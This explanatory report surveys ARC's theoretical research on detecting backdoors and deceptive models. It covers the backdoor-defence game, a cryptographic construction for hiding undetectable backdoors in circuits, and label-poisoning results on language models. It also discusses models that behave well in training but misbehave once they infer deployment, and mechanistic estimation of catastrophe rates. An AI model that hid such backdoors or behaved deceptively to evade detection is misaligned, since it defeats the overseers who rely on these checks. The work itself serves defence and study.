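1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
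4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender wins by accepting the original pair or rejecting the backdoored one. The defender also wins a backdoored round if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

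The defender has the full description of the function, much as a developer has a network's weights, and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows. But if that function is f\*, the defender never sees f.

The defender receives the suspicious input, so it doesn't have to search for the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect by examining the model alone.

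### What the random trigger gives up

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible for most function classes. As ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, the attacker could take two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw x\* before choosing f, it could choose the f that outputs 1 only on x\*, and an f\* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The attacker would then be removing a special case at x\* instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, plus an unrelated random input to judge, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

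The attacker still has considerable power. It knows the method, chooses the distribution and the original function, and designs the corruption around the trigger. It can also influence the trigger through D, but only to a limited extent. Since f and f\* must disagree on x\*, the trigger can have probability at most ε under D. If ε is one in a million, an attacker who wants a usable trigger almost every time has to spread D over about a million inputs or more.

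The attacker can no longer find one case that the defence misses and use it every time, so in this respect the game measures an average.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a related game with a different concession: the distribution is fixed, but the attacker may choose particular inputs. The attacker in each game has a power the other lacks, so neither game is simply harder.

### Defence by relearning the function

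With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Functions that output 1 only for numbers above some cut-off have VC dimension 1, because they can produce either answer on the single input 5, but no cut-off gives 1 on 5 and 0 on 9. Functions that output 1 only inside an interval have VC dimension 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two inputs, but not 1, 0, 1 on three inputs in increasing order.

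For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, but has little advantage over guessing once ε approaches 1/d.

The winning method tries to work out what the original function would have returned. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

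1. Draw about 200,000 random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion. Even if that function has a backdoor, the chance that any of the labels is wrong is at most 20 per cent.
2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. With correct labels, a predictor that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 errs on at most 0.5 per cent of random inputs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh examples, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

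Wrong labels spoil at most about a fifth of the votes, and with enough votes they almost never spoil a quarter. For a backdoor to go undetected, the predictor must then fail in at least a quarter of the votes, which has a probability of at most 2 per cent. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. Half the rounds have a backdoor and half don't, so the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of rounds.

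The argument needs a random trigger because the 0.5 per cent error rate is an average over D. An attacker who could choose x\* would look for an input on which the predictor usually fails.

No other method could do much better. The attacker can choose d inputs on which functions in F produce every possible pattern of outputs, spread D over those inputs, and flip the output only on the trigger. Every pattern is then equally plausible as the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change. In the example, this kind of attack limits any defence to 99.95 per cent.

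Christiano and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker guarantee for a defence that draws a random function that mostly agrees with the suspect one, instead of relearning the function from examples, and checks whether the two give the same answer on the input. They suggest that adding random noise to a network's weights might approximate this with little compute. The detector that Lyons Keenan and colleagues published in 2026 also uses randomly altered copies of a network, but it compares losses instead of answers.

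### Defence without learning

The predictor in the voting method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to high accuracy from random examples, whatever their distribution. For any such class, replacing the slow predictor with the learning algorithm gives a polynomial-time defence.

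A defender can win even when the functions can't be learned efficiently, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function. Christiano and colleagues used this random function to build a class of 2ⁿ functions with unrelated random outputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose, and a defender who always accepts wins.

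That example is a technicality, so they let each function make an exception on one input, specified in the function's description. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception. Learning is still infeasible. They conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace the shared random function.

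A defender who holds the function can also choose which inputs to run it on, which may make learning easier. For example, cryptographers believe it is infeasible to learn parity functions, which indicate whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, from noisy random examples, but learning them is easy with chosen queries. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, studies how to use such queries to recover a clean function without first detecting a backdoor.

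Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf whose path tests at least 17 different bits. A random input has at most a 2⁻¹⁷ chance, or about one in 131,000, of reaching any particular one of these leaves. Together they therefore receive less than 1 per cent of random inputs, which limits the false alarms.

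The trigger reaches one leaf in f and one in f\*, and the two trees give different answers on any input that reaches both leaves. If both leaves had a depth of 16 or less, at least 2⁻³² of all inputs, or about 2 in 10 billion, would reach both. The rules forbid that if ε is one in 10 billion, so at least one of the leaves must be deeper than 16. The trigger was random, so it is very unlikely to have reached a leaf that deep in f. The deep leaf is almost certainly in f\*, and the defender rejects.

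This takes about as long as running the tree once, while the known learning algorithms generally need many more runs. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it exploits how the function computes its answer, as this one does.

They also describe an obstacle to such defences, found by Thomas Read. Let f output 1 when the last two bits are both 1. Let f\* do the same but also output 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so that the two functions disagree on a single input. Read wrote f\* as a chain of logic gates that update a running value. When the last bit is 1, the running value copies the most recent bit, so it is often 1 for harmless reasons. When the last bit is 0, it records whether every bit so far has been 1, which is the condition that triggers the backdoor.

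On a random input, every gate in this chain receives each possible combination of signals with probability at least 1/8. A detector that checks individual gates for unusual signals would therefore not flag the trigger. Rewriting the formula separates the two roles and exposes a part that is 1 on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Detectors that score each part of a neural network by how unusual its activity is could fail in a similar way unless they first find a better description of the computation.

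### Hiding a backdoor in a circuit

Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This means rewriting a circuit, without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same size and behaviour it came from.

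The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. It can also make a *punctured* key, which works on every input except x\* and does not reveal the answer there. The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

- The original, f, uses the full key.
- An intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for x\* written in.
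- The backdoored circuit, f\*, also uses the punctured key but has the wrong answer for x\* written in.

The first two behave identically, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. The last two differ only in the answer hard-coded for x\*, and the punctured key gives no efficient way to tell which answer is correct. An efficient defender therefore cannot distinguish f from f\* much better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

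Unlimited computing time would reverse the result. With 128-bit inputs, f and f\* disagree on one input in about 3 × 10³⁸. If a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, the VC dimension is at most a million, and the voting method would fail with probability below 10⁻³¹. The circuit contains the information needed to catch the backdoor, but an efficient defender cannot extract it.

### From planted backdoors to deceptive models

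ARC studied this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function f corresponds to a model that is cooperative, and f\* to one that behaves well only in training. D is the training distribution, and x\* is an input that triggers the deceptive model's misbehavior. The attacker corresponds to the training process, since no person plants the backdoor.

At first, the voting result looks encouraging. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to that number. If ε were large compared with 1/d, a deceptive model would misbehave repeatedly during training, and the developer would train the misbehaviour away. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small ε, which is when the voting method works.

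But the method probably would not work on a deceptive model. It relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave when it infers that it is no longer in training. Relearning the model could also produce deceptive copies, since a similar process made the original deceptive. If the copies misbehaved on the same input, they would agree with the original, and the vote would not detect the misbehaviour. ARC accepts that the method seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

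The same thing happened with the rare-output benchmark, where search methods won without using the idea ARC wanted to test. Here the unwanted solution came with a proof, so it was easier to see which assumption it depended on.

ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences. A detector that could recognise the reasoning by which a model concludes that it is being trained would not need the trigger to be random. The proof for the tree defence also needs a random trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that already reaches a deep leaf in f, and then give it a shallow leaf in f\*.

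### Methods that see only the finished weights

Boolean circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector that examines a network's finished weights and the current input can work on every network. This limit applies to every detector tested on the quirky models and planted backdoors, and to any future method with the same information, however well it reads activations.

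The theorem does not establish how common such networks are. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction. It finds it more plausible that training could hide a mechanism in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot explain most of what trained networks do. In the builder–breaker method, an unlikely failure is enough to reject a strategy, so ARC cannot dismiss the theorem just because such networks may be rare.

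In the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) examines how a hidden rule of this kind could enter a model. The attacker can only choose labels for training examples. The labels teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, such as a particular writing style. Kaneko's main argument is that if training on the labelled examples installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training on labels cannot install it either.

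Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret known only to the attacker. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance.

This is some reassurance that poisoned labels alone cannot create a backdoor with cryptographic protection. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them. The result also does not cover attackers who control the randomness of training, edit the weights or choose the function directly, as in ARC's game. It has little bearing on deceptive alignment, because a model that works out for itself when to misbehave needs no labelled triggers.

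### Watching the model form

The obfuscation proof also suggests how a defender could detect the backdoor. A defender with the full key K, which the attacker had while building the backdoor, could compute the correct answer for x\* and compare it with the circuit's. In 2024, ARC pointed out that a developer can similarly observe the whole training process, and proposed a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.

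By 2026, this had become a central part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. An ARC researcher wrote that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if an adversary could obfuscate them. The plan is to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, and give it as advice to a mechanistic estimator, which predicts the model's behaviour from its weights. As in ARC's earlier idea of a parallel process, the estimator would receive each fact as the model learned it, so a harmful plan that depended on the fact would raise the estimated risk. The researcher accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by design.

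The theorem does not apply here, because it assumes a defender without this information. But nobody has shown that the extra information is enough. In the proof, the attacker's record contains a short key that settles the question, whereas a training record contains a long series of weights and gradients, and each set of weights may be as hard to interpret as the one before. ARC hopes that small changes will be easier to understand as they happen. The researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

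The difficulty of finding explanations has worried ARC for years. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called it a natural candidate for the main technical risk in the plan. Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC* as a bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours, so he hopes it can find their explanations too. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

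If the explanation has to come from the finished circuit, obfuscation is a direct counterexample to the bet that one can be found, because an obfuscated circuit is easy to build but infeasible to understand. The bet therefore depends on following the construction from the start. Even if it succeeds, it would not help someone who receives a finished model without its training record.

### The distance from real networks

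A defence that wins this game works against every attacker the rules allow, including those nobody has thought of. None of the empirical benchmarks can provide that guarantee. A failure in the game is also more informative than one on a benchmark, because it comes with a specific attack. After the Llama results, EleutherAI could not tell whether its detectors were poor or no detector could do the task. The obfuscation theorem answers that question for circuits, subject to its assumptions, and shows what further information a defender might need.

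But the guarantees are hard to apply to a real network. If a model with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, the proven bound for the voting method is better than guessing only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Kaneko calls such bounds loose at the scale of current language models, so the method might do better in practice, but the theorem would not explain why. The exact version of the voting method would also take far too long to run. The tree defence is fast, but it needs uniformly random inputs, and neural networks have no obvious counterpart to a leaf's depth.

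Christiano and colleagues also know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest circuits with few layers of gates as a test case, because these are hard to learn under a standard assumption. An efficient defence for these circuits could not rely on learning, so it would be better evidence for ARC's approach than the voting method.

ARC has also suggested changing the attacker's constraint. In one version, the attacker may choose any trigger that passes a test that takes a lot of computation to check. This better resembles the case of a model that reasons at length about whether it is in training, and it would remove the random trigger that both the voting and tree defences depend on.

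## Does beating random sampling on random networks lead back to the worst case?

By 2025, ARC had moved from rare tokens to the more general problem of estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This includes estimating a catastrophe rate, which is the average output of a catastrophe detector. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) beat sampling for wide networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. But the worst-case goal concerns one trained network that may be deceptive, so the result helps only if ARC can extend it to trained weights.

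### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling at the same cost. The fullest statement is in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Let M be a network architecture with weights θ, which reads a context c and a random input x. The conjecture is that each architecture has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, with which G meets three conditions at every error tolerance ε:

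1. G takes no longer than a constant times the cost of 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right side of the inequality is the average squared error of random sampling with 1/ε² runs. Without the context, the explanation could simply include the network's average output, and G could copy it. The context prevents this because a short explanation cannot list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

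ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit's output depends on just 10 of its input bits, and its outputs on the 1,024 possible settings of those bits look random. The explanation can specify which bits matter, but G must still run the circuit to compute the outputs. If G has time for 512 runs, it can compute the outputs for half of the settings and estimate that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement.

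For rare failures, however, matching sampling is a very weak requirement. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10¹² and the budget is a million runs. The inequality then allows an error of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the true failure rate, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the inequality does not imply this.

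### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer, a researcher there, gives the working rule that an estimator must never depend on the assumption that behaviour on untried inputs resembles behaviour on tried ones. The rule applies to the whole network, to each of its parts, and to anything a researcher builds from them.

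Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. Random sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent, because it treats the unchecked numbers as similar to the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that half of all numbers have an even number of prime factors and that checking one number gives no information about the others. The 1,000 checks found 20 more even cases than the expected 500, which raises its estimate only to 50.000002 per cent.

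If the results behave like independent coin tosses, the true share will typically be within about 0.0015 percentage points of 50 per cent. Sampling with 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 1.6 points, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer. But if a hidden pattern gave 52 per cent of numbers an even count, sampling would eventually reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50 per cent until someone pointed it out. Winer acknowledges that such an estimator could perform terribly. ARC claims that when the independence assumption fails, some argument explains why, and the estimator can use that argument as advice.

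A mechanistic estimator may still run a network on particular inputs, even randomly chosen ones, but it cannot treat the results as representative.

Neither QLD nor GA-AMLS follows this rule. QLD recombines pieces of activations from sampled runs, so it assumes that unseen pieces resemble those it has seen. GA-AMLS fits a distribution to sampled activations and uses it to judge which other activations are plausible. Both methods also whiten the activations using correlations measured in the sample, but Winer forbids inferring that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated in a sample. He allows an estimator to learn about the *input data* from samples, because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to people. That exception does not cover these methods, since the benchmark specified its input distributions exactly and the activations they learn from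 are part of the model's behaviour.

The search methods break the rule too, because they average over sampled inputs. By Winer's definition, every method tested on the rare-output benchmark generalised from samples, so the ranking is not evidence about estimators that work from the weights alone. ARC researchers don't always use "mechanistic" so strictly. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe the 2024 study as covering both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods.

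### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues studied *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function φ to each unit. With L hidden layers, the output is

M_θ(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x)).

In most of the experiments, φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every layer has n units, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs X are independent standard normal numbers, and the task is to estimate E_X[M_θ(X)], the average of each output over all inputs. The estimator receives one network's weights and must estimate that network's average outputs. The researchers average over random weights only when they score the estimates.

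Their method, *cumulant propagation*, computes the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K, without running any inputs through the network. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarise a joint distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three variables after subtracting their means. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

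A network with two units per layer shows how this works for K = 2. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let the first weight matrix produce

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact because multiplying by a matrix changes means and covariances in a simple way.

The method then applies ReLU. A standard normal variable has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 after ReLU, and the method computes both exactly. It approximates the new covariance by multiplying the old covariance by the average slope of ReLU at each of the two units. The slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it averages 0.5. The method therefore estimates the new covariance as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the true value is 0.18.

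Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Its mean is 0, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38. The method treats this difference as normal with a standard deviation of 0.62, so it estimates the mean after another ReLU as 0.62 × 0.399 ≈ 0.25, while the correct value is 0.178.

The estimate is poor because the network is so narrow. When z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35 per cent of the time, the difference is exactly zero, and a normal distribution can't put that much probability on a single value. In a network 256 units wide, each unit sums 256 small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to normal. The covariances between different units are also smaller, typically about 1/√n, so they are approximated more accurately. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects part of the remaining error.

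Variances, unlike covariances between different units, do not shrink as the network gets wider. More generally, the size of a cumulant depends strongly on whether it repeats a unit. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants with repeated units separately, as in the example with variances, and for odd K they also keep one summary number from the next order up. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as width increased.

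Higher orders take a lot of computation. At width 256, a full list of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million entries. A *factorised* version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

The main theorem assumes a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent normal weights with variance 2/n, where n is the network's width. It covers any error tolerance ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. As n grows, the basic algorithm achieves an average squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling up to a constant factor. A second theorem shows that if ε² is O(1/n²), the factorised algorithm takes time O(n/ε²), so it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n.

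ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not strictly cover the networks in most of the experiments, though Wu and colleagues expect more work would extend the proofs. The theorems also treat depth as a constant. For the dependence on depth, they conjecture that their method's squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where c_K depends only on K. This bound grows with depth, whereas the error of sampling does not.

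The experiments used networks up to 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The correct answers for each network came from about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the factorised algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

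These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. Extra operations that make up a small fraction of the count took most of the running time, and the researchers expect better code to fix this.

They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much compute as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities of about 2 in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. Random sampling with the same compute would have a typical error of 1,000 per cent. The algorithm beat every baseline until the probability was about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

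This result is better than any method achieved without calibration on the rare-output benchmark, but the event is simpler. A wide random network has no structure that hides the event. The input to the threshold is a sum of many small contributions, so the algorithm only has to estimate the tail of a nearly normal distribution accurately.

A developer can also train against the estimates from cumulant propagation, because they change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues used this to train a small network, 8 units wide, to imitate a random one 16 units wide without running either network on any input. The training worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar compute per step. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and the weights stop being random after the first steps of training. The experiment shows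 that training against a mechanistic estimate is possible, but it tested ordinary imitation rather than removing a rare failure.

### Sampling as the method to beat

On the rare-output benchmark, importance sampling was a competing method from outside ARC's programme, and when it won, ARC could reply that it would fail on a well-hidden trigger. Here the goal is to beat sampling, so a method that does worse than sampling has failed. Sampling is hard to beat for ordinary averages because it works equally well whatever the network's internal structure. It is much weaker for rare events, because an estimate of zero is more accurate once the probability falls below one over the number of samples. Beating sampling on rare events therefore means little unless the method also beats always estimating zero, as cumulant propagation did.

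Beating sampling does not show that a method is mechanistic, however. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the problem into a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit an algorithm that reads the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates their average activations within a fixed computing budget. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best ones to be mechanistic. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it is confident someone can improve them.

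Some entries have not been purely mechanistic. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), uses the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output. The network's average output over normally distributed inputs is therefore a known constant times its average over a sphere, and cubature estimates this second average from the network's outputs at carefully chosen points. This method need not use random numbers, but it still generalises from the inputs it has tried. The Alignment Research Center had offered the absence of random sampling as a simple but imperfect test of whether a method is mechanistic, and cubature can pass that test without being purely mechanistic.

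Another entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the estimates from a form of covariance propagation (weighted 75 per cent) and random sampling (25 per cent). The organisers' impression was that the best entries in the warm-up round fed the results of third-order cumulant propagation into learned networks, which refined the estimates. Ordinary statistical and machine-learning techniques can therefore improve scores on this proxy too, though in these two cases they built on cumulant methods.

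The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded to this possibility by offering a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, though most of the money goes to the highest scores. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, so a method's score may not match its research value here either.

The published entries may also be unrepresentative. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and that nearly all of those 864 had no public explanation.

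The first phase used networks 256 units wide with 32 layers. The second, which accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 units wide with 16 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The ratio of depth to width therefore falls from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture about depth is right, this reduces the error bound for third-order cumulant propagation by a factor of 8³, or 512, so good results in the second phase would not show that anyone had solved the problem of depth.

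### Why random weights are not enough

An estimator can have low average error over random weights and still fail completely on rare networks. Suppose a hidden trigger requires the 256 weights leading into one unit to have a particular pattern of signs. Random weights have that pattern with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so failing on every such network would barely change an estimator's average error. But training can produce the pattern, so a deceptive model can escape the guarantee, which covers only the average.

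The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knows of a simple case where cumulant propagation should fail. If a network has a single, very wide hidden layer and someone chooses the weights of its second layer adversarially, the largest cumulants may be of high order, and a method that drops them may lose the most important information. In 2025, ARC had a different approach to this case, which gives the estimator advice in the form of certain coefficients that describe the network's function. ARC believed that an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training, but had only partly worked out how to turn them into an estimate efficiently.

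The matching sampling principle is much stronger than the theorem about random networks. It covers *all* weights, so an adversary may choose them after seeing the estimator. In return, the defender gets an explanation written for those weights, though for a real network somebody has to find it.

### Turning an unusual network into a typical one

ARC wants advice to reduce the hard case to one it can already handle. For example, suppose a small circuit outputs 1 exactly when x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 1, and each bit is independently 1 half the time. An estimator that treats the two conditions as independent puts the probability of outputting 1 at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the correct answer is 1/8 because both conditions use x₂. Advice that identifies the shared bit corrects the estimate.

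The same idea could apply to a matrix of weights. Suppose training changes a random 256 × 256 matrix R into R + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of 256 numbers. The new matrix may be extremely unlikely under the original random distribution. But if the estimator receives u and v, it can treat the matrix as a typical draw from a distribution centred on uvᵀ. This advice contains 512 numbers, while the matrix contains 65,536. Wu and colleagues propose this general approach for partly trained networks whose weights combine a structured and a random component, but leave the details to future work.

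The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made some progress of this kind on a simpler problem, estimating the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros, which is rare for a wide layer. *Competing with sampling* reports a mechanistic method that competes with sampling when the rows of weights point in random directions. ARC also believed it had largely solved the case where the rows share one preferred direction, but it had no general solution for rows with arbitrary correlations and left open whether learned rows would need advice. Its later work on expectations of random products extends these methods to other random problems, but those problems still lack the structure that training adds.

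For trained networks in general, ARC's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. If a network has structure that would make the estimator inaccurate, describing that structure should also make it possible to describe the weights more briefly. An estimator that works on every network with no efficient compression could then work on the compressed description instead of the original weights.

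Winer connects this to *sophistication*, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which an object looks typical. A random string has low sophistication, because "a random string of this length" describes everything important about it. The hope is that a strange set of weights will also look typical once the estimator is given the right distribution. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without human games. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it, but only by repeating the training. Useful advice might therefore include a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

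ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle, meant to make the advice findable. It conjectures that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that runs alongside it, takes at most a constant times as long, and produces the advice. Watching training may also avoid the obfuscation barrier, which applies to finished weights. If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

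This version limits the error on average over the random seeds used in training. If one training run in a million produced a deceptive model, the estimator could fail on that run and still have a small average error. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives as advice, because the explanation may include facts that only the training record shows, such as that training searched through many random networks and kept an unusual one. The guarantee therefore depends on the explaining algorithm capturing everything important that training adds.

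The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested its understanding of the structure networks learn in training on very small models. *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, released models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Cumulant propagation beat sampling on four-layer random networks with about 330,000 parameters. Random networks are easier despite their size because the estimator can assume that none of the weights were chosen for a purpose.

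The step from random to trained networks is still mostly conjecture. The researcher Winer calls many of the ideas about it half-baked. He thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a major advance, but ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case. He has also said that continued failure on simple examples would be a red flag.

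## How did researchers weigh tractability against fidelity when ordering the work?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept the worst case as its goal, but it has repeatedly moved its daily work to easier settings. Its researchers argued that simple cases are quicker to learn from, and that there is little point in refining one step of a plan if a more doubtful step may make the whole plan fail. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who doubts the plan, thinks they put off the most doubtful step.

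### Theory first

Christiano founded ARC in 2021. It started with theory because researchers can reject most algorithms on paper without building them. ARC says on its website that it expects to keep working on theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about their tractability or grows enough to branch out. In the long run, it expects to combine theory with experiments and work with AI companies.

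*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside review of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time staff work on ARC's agenda, and still lists the worst case as the agenda's target. A shortage of people may have limited ARC's experiments as much as its method did, though this is an inference.

An early version of ARC's plan had three steps: define what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, but had no simple argument that the second was feasible.

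In July 2023, Mark Xu told podcast host Daniel Filan that ARC's progress on this plan was about where he would have hoped, after a slow first quarter and a better second one. ARC had a formal problem statement for one simple class of circuits and a somewhat more accurate estimator. Xu thought the hardest part would be defining explanations in a way that also made them possible to find. He thought using them was unlikely to be where the plan failed.

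Xu did not expect much from experiments on anomaly detection at that stage. He said that fine-tuning and other standard methods could already solve the available test problems, but in ways that probably would not work in more complicated settings. A good score would therefore be weak evidence of progress. The only relevant project he could name was one at Redwood Research, presumably the measurement-tampering benchmark released later that year. ARC's staff wrote code to check their estimators and search for counterexamples, but he did not count this as experimental work. He suspected that nobody was doing the experiments he would want, but did not say what they were.

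Xu also described an easier version of anomaly detection. A developer collects a million inputs on which the AI behaved well, then flags any new mechanism that didn't appear on those inputs. People inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to a permitted list. Xu expected a false alarm rate of about one in a million, because any more common mechanism would already have appeared in the collected inputs.

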